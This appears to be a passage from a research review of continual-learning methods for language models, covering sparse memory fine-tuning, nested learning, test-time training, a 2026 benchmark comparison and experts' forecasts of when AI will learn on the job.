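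Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, changing 500 memory slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. In a second experiment, which used 1,824 short passages, the model again learned the new material as well as it did with the other methods and forgot much less.

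The main comparison used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and a version of Adam for the other two, because each learned best that way. This seems fair, since the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same version of Adam. Testing on facts is a bigger limitation. Lin and colleagues concede that retrieval is the natural way to handle facts today, and they hope sparse updates will eventually help with skills such as coding, where it is unclear what to retrieve.

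The experiment also taught the model few facts relative to the size of its memory. If every fact changed a different 500 slots, 1,000 facts would use half the table. The 10,000 facts that an accounts assistant might collect in six months would need five times as many slots as the table has, so facts would have to share slots. In three examples that the researchers examined, the model needed only 25 to 100 slots to answer correctly, which would ease the problem. But no one has yet measured how interference builds up over a long series of facts.

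In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feedforward layers of an already trained Qwen 2.5 model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, with memory layers. They trained the new parts on general instructions to repair the damage, then taught the model facts. Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, although the best rule for choosing which memory slots to update differed between data sets. With this method, a developer could adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. But the model is smaller than the one in the original experiment and built differently, so the two results don't form a scaling curve or give a slope.

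If interference falls as the table grows, developers might reduce forgetting by adding memory instead of compute, since the model reads the same number of slots per token regardless of the table's size. A plot of forgetting against compute would then leave out table size, the variable that mattered. To test this, researchers would need to vary table size and model size separately, over a much longer series of facts.

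### Parts that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google trace the problem to how fast a model's parts change. When a transformer is in use, its attention layers take in every new token immediately, but its feedforward weights never change. The researchers compare this to a form of amnesia in which people keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

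Their model, Hope, adds update speeds between these extremes by replacing the feedforward layers with a series of memory modules that update at different rates. In an accounting assistant, one module might update after every invoice, another daily and another monthly. The fast modules adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow ones keep knowledge longer. Behrouz and colleagues argue that such a model can partly recover forgotten knowledge, because some of it survives in modules that update at a different rate.

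Hope also learns how to modify itself. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, describes the self-modifying module as five linked memories. They store content, produce the keys and values for new content, and control how fast the module learns and how much it retains. The learning rule can therefore change as the model processes input. In image networks, unrestricted self-modification made training unstable, so *VisionHOPE* limits the step size.

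Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, recognising new classes, answering questions about a new body of text, and reasoning over long documents. They report promising results but describe their designs as proofs of concept.

Part of Behrouz and colleagues' case for Hope is that stacking more layers might not improve a model's ability to adapt quickly or learn continually. If so, current designs would leave part of the gap open at any compute budget, and a design with more update speeds, such as Hope, might close it. Good test scores can't establish this, because the same saving in compute at every scale could also produce them.

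Updating modules at different speeds also may not remove the trade-off between learning and retention. A module that changes once a month keeps old knowledge because it changes so rarely, but this makes it slow to absorb a correction that should be permanent. The model still needs a way to choose which lessons move from the fast modules to the slow ones. Hope learns to make that choice in training, so its success probably depends on how closely its training resembles the work it does afterward.

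A still more radical approach is to stop sending error signals back through the whole network. Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, trained a small model with local rules, in which each part learns from information available at that part. Across 15 kinds of text, it forgot much less than a transformer of the same size that used an older protection against forgetting. But it was substantially less accurate, so it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

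### Training on the context while reading it

Test-time training changes a model's weights as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start from a transformer whose attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. To remember anything older, the model trains on it:

1. The model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
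2. It measures its prediction error and takes one training step to reduce it.
3. It reads the next batch with the updated weights.

If b is the number of tokens in a batch and ℓ the prediction error on each token, the update after batch i is

W_i = W_(i−1) − (η/b)·Σℓ′(W_(i−1))

where ℓ′ is the gradient of the error and the sum runs over the batch. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each of those blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

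Ordinary pretraining makes a model good at predicting text with its current weights, but not necessarily at learning from a few training steps. In a toy version of the experiment, test-time training on an ordinary model helped only slightly. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate test-time training during pretraining. The model updates its weights as it reads a training text, and the outer training then adjusts its starting weights to lower the error it makes after those updates. This is called meta-learning, because the model learns starting weights from which it can learn well.

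#### How the loss scales with context length

The main test used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. Test-time training had a lower loss than full attention, and the gap stayed the same as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. Two other efficient designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell further behind full attention as the context grew.

The compute this method needs to read a context grows linearly with the context's length, rather than quadratically as with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, it was already 2.7 times faster than full attention.

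In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model with full attention took 61 days on one chip to read six months of office work, or 40 million tokens. With a window of 8,000 tokens and training steps on only the last quarter of the network, a rough calculation gives about seven hours. It is unclear whether the model would remember enough, because the tests covered only 128 training steps of 1,000 tokens each, and six months of work would take about 40,000 steps.

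Some results also suggest that the method retains less information than its loss implies. Most of its lead over full attention comes from tokens early in the context, and full attention does much better on at least one test. This is expected, because the method compresses its context. The average loss over all tokens can be low even if the model drops a few details, but in office work one wrong digit in an account number may send a payment to the wrong company.

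Tandon and colleagues' method can write experience into weights with little computation, but it starts each new text from the same initial weights. To keep the updates, a user would have to save the changed weights and continue from them. Hou and colleagues use this kind of persistence to decide whether learning during use counts as continual learning, because most computation during use leaves the model unchanged after it answers. Tandon and colleagues' main results don't show what happens when the same weights keep accumulating experience for months.

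### The July 2026 comparison

Each of these methods has its own tests, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts eight methods through the same stages of new material, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

- **Prompt-based methods** leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds to and edits a written playbook.
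- **Supervised methods** are ordinary fine-tuning and a version of self-distillation.
- **Reinforcement-learning methods** train on the model's own answers. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones.
- **Context compression** includes Cartridges, which trains a small key-value cache to stand in for a large body of text, and In-place TTT, which makes temporary weight changes for each input.

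#### Unrelated tasks

The model learned tool use, then financial calculations, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. ACE also improved and then fell back. Only self-distillation finished at or above the untrained model's scores on all three tasks. SDPO finished above its starting level in finance and biology. Neither form of compression improved steadily across the tasks.

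#### Changed facts

The next test used facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and others that stayed the same. GEPA learned the changed facts best, scoring 0.24, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Nothing in its training was designed to preserve them. Self-distillation learned little, and its score on the unchanged facts halved from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO beat the untrained model on the changed facts by 1.6 points on average and 6.2 at best, without lowering its score on the unchanged ones.

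The paper concludes that self-distillation corrupts stable knowledge, but its own follow-up test contradicts this. Many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting or lists. After the researchers filtered those out and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer reduced accuracy on the unchanged facts, although it still failed to learn the new ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22, against 0.17 for the untrained model. The advantage of reinforcement learning is also small given the size of the tests. Each stage of the original version tested 50 changed facts, so a gain of 6.2 points amounts to about three questions.

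The failure to learn may come from how the comparison adapts self-distillation. It uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which the paper describes as pulling the student back towards its earlier predictions. That would make it hard to replace an outdated fact. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, the teacher has the new fact in its context and is updated along with the student, and the model learned 89% of the new material. The comparison also trained for only about 16 steps per stage, a single pass through the data, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues typically used four passes to teach new facts. The comparison is good evidence that a strong pull towards earlier predictions blocks updating, but weaker evidence against self-distillation itself.

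#### Weak and noisy signals

In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years. It ranks the answers in each group, so it can reinforce bad reasoning when luck largely determines which prediction turns out right. GEPA filled its instructions with generic advice about financial analysis, and ACE fitted past years but failed on later ones.

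Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, and Cartridges stayed at 55% to 58% on both past and future years. These results look too noisy to rank the methods. Each year had only 50 test reports, so 62% on a single year would be 31 correct predictions, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Self-distillation also scored only about 50% on the years it was trained on. If it had learned a real pattern, it should have done better than chance on those years too.

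#### Work that builds on earlier actions

In the last test, agents carried out linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40%, though that model was imitating an expert, not learning from its own experience. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

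An accounts office has all four kinds of change. Its staff take on unrelated tasks, suppliers move banks, fraud shows up only as a weak pattern across many invoices, and each month's books start from the last month's entries. No method in the comparison handled all four, and the reason seems to be how the methods work. A written prompt is quick to edit, but nothing stops an edit from undoing what already works. Keeping a model close to its old predictions preserves the outdated ones along with the sound ones. A larger model might reduce these trade-offs, but almost every test used a single model size, so the comparison can't show whether any method changes the slope.

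### Compression and combined methods in later work

Later studies test compression on larger models than they use for weight updates. In *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote their memory after every action and discarded the rest of the history. Across Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, this greatly reduced the text the models had to process, but it lowered the success rate on command-line tasks for all except Kimi K3. Four models from three developers don't reveal a trend with size, but they show that a leading model can still lose useful information when it summarises its own work.

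Hoy and colleagues then improved the method in open models by training the weights. They combined GRPO with a form of distillation in which the teacher sees the full history and the student sees only the compressed memory. The principle is the same as in self-distillation, but the model learns how to take notes instead of learning the facts in the notes.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found a similar division of labour in agents that already kept a record of their experience. The record reduced how often they looked things up. Adding GRPO kept lookups low and made the agents inspect and verify more task-specific details, which SDPO did not do consistently. Weight updates may therefore be most useful at first for teaching a model how to use its record, a general skill that a provider could train once for all its customers.

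None of these research experiments tracked a commercial product whose weights changed as customers used it, so they give no evidence about how well the methods work over months of unplanned updates.

| Method | Scale of the tests | What the results imply about scale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | Probably a scale-dependent gain on one task; too few sizes to tell whether it keeps growing |
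| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, plus a separate 0.5-billion model | Cannot tell; the size of the memory may matter more than compute |
| Nested Learning and Hope | Proof-of-concept models | Cannot tell; the argument for a lower floor is untested |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion parameters, contexts up to 128,000 tokens | Constant lead in loss as context grows; a better slope for the cost of long contexts |
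| Prompt-based methods | 8 billion parameters, 32 billion in one test | Cannot tell |
| Reinforcement learning in the July comparison | 8 billion parameters | Cannot tell |
| Context compression | 8 billion parameters for Cartridges; leading 2026 models for rewriting memory | Lower cost, but no measured trend in learning |

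## Expert judgement and forecasts

Patel (2025) started much of the recent argument in June of that year with two forecasts, each at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. The second was that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand the channel, its audience and its owner's taste as well as a human editor would.

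Patel saw no obvious way to add continual learning to language models. He chose 2032 partly because seven years is a long time in AI. Seven years earlier, the first GPT model had only just come out. Other forecasters have given dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s, partly because they disagree about what is missing.

### Scale with small changes

In July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kantrowitz (2025) that there may already be evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and that scale plus a slightly different way of thinking would solve it. He compared it to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, before developers largely overcame it by using reinforcement learning and letting models write down their working. For continual learning, he suggested much longer contexts, or training with two loops, one for learning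 within each episode and one for learning across episodes.

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei saw a "good chance" that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. He also doubted that AI companies need a solution, since a coding agent reads a company's code into its context and starts work, while a new programmer may take six months to understand it. Patel objected that few other jobs have a written record as complete as code. Asked when an AI editor would match a human with six months' experience, Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten years.

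The precedent of reasoning models supports the case for a modest new method more than the case for compute alone, because reinforcement learning changed how developers trained them. Patel points out that the idea looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Amodei told Kantrowitz that the only obstacle to a context of 100 million words today is the engineering needed to serve it. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 100 million words is about 130 million tokens, which one chip would need almost two years to process with full attention. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gave an 80% chance that the context windows of leading models would stay around one million tokens through 2026.

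Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gives compute a larger role. Transformer quotes him as saying that developers need only keep scaling to get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Results on Continual Learning Bench give this view little support so far, because larger models did not clearly gain more from experience, but he may still be right.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a more detailed version of this view in a reply to Patel. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models do this worse than people because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree and they are shrinking.

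Greenblatt still doesn't expect a quick solution. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3×10^23 FLOPs, while training runs will soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as much. A model that learned as efficiently as a person with the same compute would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He expects AI systems to automate AI research before they match the best human sample efficiency, and he warns that efficient learning may need far more compute per example than a brain uses.

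### A different kind of learner

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and called this gap very fundamental. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He still wants a lot of compute, but he thinks a better way of learning has to come first.

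Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company on a similar belief. His models predict a compressed description of what will happen next instead of the exact words or pixels. He wants to pair them with a system that acts, observes the consequences and applies what it learns to new situations.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue for a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximation. A larger model trained in advance would have a better approximation, but it would still need updating. For example, an accounts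 assistant can't learn from pretraining which bank a supplier will move to next year. If they are right, more compute before release would reduce errors only up to a point.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that the update has to go into the weights. A line in the assistant's notes would be enough for the new bank.

Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This claim goes well beyond the results of Dohare and colleagues, who mainly tested whether the method preserves plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and not whether a network retains what it learned earlier without access to old data.

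*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, gives the most sceptical forecast. It puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II for 60,000 simulated years to reach the top league. Even on absurdly generous assumptions, a human professional has practised for about 23 years, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster. More data can make up for slow learning if the game stays the same, but a slow learner can't keep up with the new tactics that opponents invent.

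This comparison concerns training the weights, where hardly anyone disputes that AI learns far less efficiently, but it leaves out learning in context, which needs only a few examples. The 99.9% probability that the missing research ideas won't arrive within seven years is also hard to justify, because the essay concedes that nobody knows when they will.

### New methods on top of today's models

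Patel has become more optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compared continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving.

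He also cited the companies' spending as evidence. They pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills on the job. One reply is that it's cheaper to teach common tools once than to have every user's model learn them separately. Patel accepted this for browsers but said most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

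In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he no longer thought model architecture was the main bottleneck, and he saw several ideas that ought to work, including self-distillation. In his sketch of how learning might look at the end of 2027, a model works alongside someone for a week, and if the person approves of the result, the company trains what the model learned into its weights. A year earlier he had seen no obvious way to do this.

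Transformer reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major update to the algorithms and thinks the field is three to five big papers away from solving continual learning. But in October 2025 he said that agents able to work like an employee or intern would take about a decade (Willison, 2025). The two forecasts are consistent if each paper's idea takes a couple of years to find, scale up and make reliable.

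Researchers closest to the new methods are cautious. *Nested Learning*'s lead author, Ali Behrouz, told an investor that what he had presented might be enough, but he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learns like a person would have to collect its own training data from its experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories.

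Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel with an earlier date. He agreed about the tax task but gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to become better programmers than any human by about early 2028 and then to speed up AI research so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 arrives in 2028.

The forecasts cover quite different achievements:

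| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Learns any white-collar job as a person does | Even odds by 2032 | A new method, not yet visible |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Flexible learning during use | Even odds by end of 2028 | Modest methods first, better ones from AI-run research |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like employees | About a decade | Several new methods |
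| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 years after a first release in 2026 | Gradual refinement |
| Amodei, February 2026 | An AI editor as good as a human with six months' experience | Roughly even odds within 1 to 3 years | Scale, perhaps with a modest method |

### Whether 2026 brought a solution

Sholto Douglas, a prominent Anthropic researcher, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #148* lists Douglas's predictions among the news of late December 2025, about a year before they came due.

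Much depends on what people would count as continual learning. The lowest standard is a commercial product that improves with use, and Anthropic's "dreaming" feature arguably met it in May by reorganising an agent's notes between sessions. A higher standard is a product whose weights learn different lessons for different customers without losing old abilities. In June, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reported that no such model had appeared. The coding tool Cursor updates a model from over 400 million requests a day, but the model learns the same thing from every user, namely which suggested edits people accept. The highest standard is Patel's editor, or an accounts assistant that is as useful after six months as an employee who has worked there equally long.

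"Solved" should mean at least the second bar, and by early December 2026 no developer appears to have announced a system that meets it. The results on Continual Learning Bench and in the July comparison don't suggest that one exists either. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that the newest leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is smarter than earlier models but less useful in many ways. Unless something appears in the last weeks of the year, Douglas's prediction has probably failed. Patel's prediction of a first release called continual learning did better, if dreaming counts as one.

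A company could also have a working method and keep it out of its products for safety reasons. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted by Transformer, warned in January that safety tests may stop being valid if a model keeps learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, notes that many alignment techniques assume the model doesn't change. Amodei has suggested leaving continual learning out of AI systems to keep them safe. The lack of a product is therefore weaker evidence about the state of the research than about what an office can buy.

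A forecasting question with written criteria would avoid some of this ambiguity. *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, a small play-money market, stood at 39% in October 2025, and no current value was available. It requires a major conceptual advance in how general-purpose models learn from their context during use, and a paper with a good result is not enough. It also excludes improvement that comes only from scaling. If Lambert were right and scaling alone solved continual learning, the market would resolve to "no", so its price reflects only the chance of a solution through a new method.

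### Continual learning in timeline models

Some forecasts of AGI leave out continual learning. Benjamin Todd's March 2025 case for AGI by 2030 rested on four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while answering, and better software around the model. Extrapolations of METR's time horizons also leave out continual learning, because the model starts each test afresh. Such forecasts assume either that AGI doesn't need continual learning or that existing trends will produce it.

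Patel treats continual learning as a separate obstacle with its own forecast date. *AI 2027* includes it as a gradual process. Kokotajlo, replying to Patel, says that developers in the scenario fine-tune a model on new data every week and later every day, using more and more records of real work. They use this clumsy method from early 2027 and move to more elegant ones by the middle of the year. The early stages of this process resemble the fine-tuning with replay that researchers can already do.

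#### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute and timelines, doubts that continual learning alone would bring AGI forward in 2026–2028. He separates how strong a skill is from how widely a model can apply it. Pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can give it strong skills, such as gold-medal ability in mathematics, but only in the narrow areas for which developers build tasks. He thinks at the compute available until about 2029–2031, AGI needs reinforcement learning that works on any skill, and that learning on the job does not automatically provide this.

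Continual learning could still bring AGI closer by helping to pay for compute. If it made AI more useful to businesses, it would help fund training systems of five gigawatts or more by 2028–2030.

Nesov makes a potentially important exception for AI systems that use reinforcement learning to teach themselves whatever skill they lack. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a speculative method, also called dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its work and trains its weights by practising in them. Continual learning of this kind would come close to the general training that Nesov says is missing, but his argument would still hold if continual learning came from self-distillation on a bookkeeper's corrections. One critic objected that any working method would let AI complete much longer tasks. That is plausible, but longer tasks in familiar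 domains would not provide the breadth that concerns Nesov.

#### Forethought on data bottlenecks

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) forecasts that AI will match human researchers at AI research while still needing far more data than a person to learn a new skill, because it will make up for this by being fast, numerous and knowledgeable. In this forecast, AI systems then improve their own software faster and faster, a process called a software intelligence explosion, and invent a learning algorithm about as sample-efficient as a person.

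Weak sample efficiency would slow the early part of this process. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature, so an AI could match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. AI companies could address it by generating large amounts of teaching material or by improving how models learn. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

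Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer between domains much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. An algorithm developed on digital tasks should therefore also work on a real job, given data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from. AI would have to shadow individual employees to learn what only they know. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

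Patel had already disputed the first step, calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. This seems too strong, because a system can search for better algorithms by running huge numbers of experiments, even if it learns little from each one. But Forethought agrees that poor generalisation might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over time.

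The finding that the largest past gains in efficiency depended on growing compute could also undermine Forethought's forecast. During a software intelligence explosion, compute grows slowly by definition. Forethought uses a parameter, r, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If algorithms improve only half as fast when training compute stays constant, r halves, so a value of 1.6 would become 0.8 and the explosion would fizzle out. Forethought says this could very plausibly happen, but classes it as a compute bottleneck, not a data bottleneck. While compute grows slowly, a new learning method whose advantage showed only at large scale would be especially hard to find.

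### How far to trust the forecasters

Amodei and Douglas know about unpublished experiments that outsiders can't check. They also work for a company that benefits if customers and investors believe the problem will soon disappear or hardly matters, and Amodei has argued both. Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton and Javed have the opposite interest, since their companies have little reason to exist if larger language models are enough. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Behrouz's doubt that his own method will be enough, or Amodei telling Kantrowitz that there was a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years.

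Forecasters' past accuracy can be used to roughly correct their current forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

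If the same factor of one to three applied here, Douglas's forecast of one year would become one to three years, ending between now and late 2028. Amodei's year or two would become one to six years, giving a range from early 2027 to early 2032 that includes both Kokotajlo's and Patel's dates. But Todd measured a period when the main methods were already known and mostly needed scaling. If continual learning needs an idea that nobody has had yet, those 18 months are a poor guide to when it will come.
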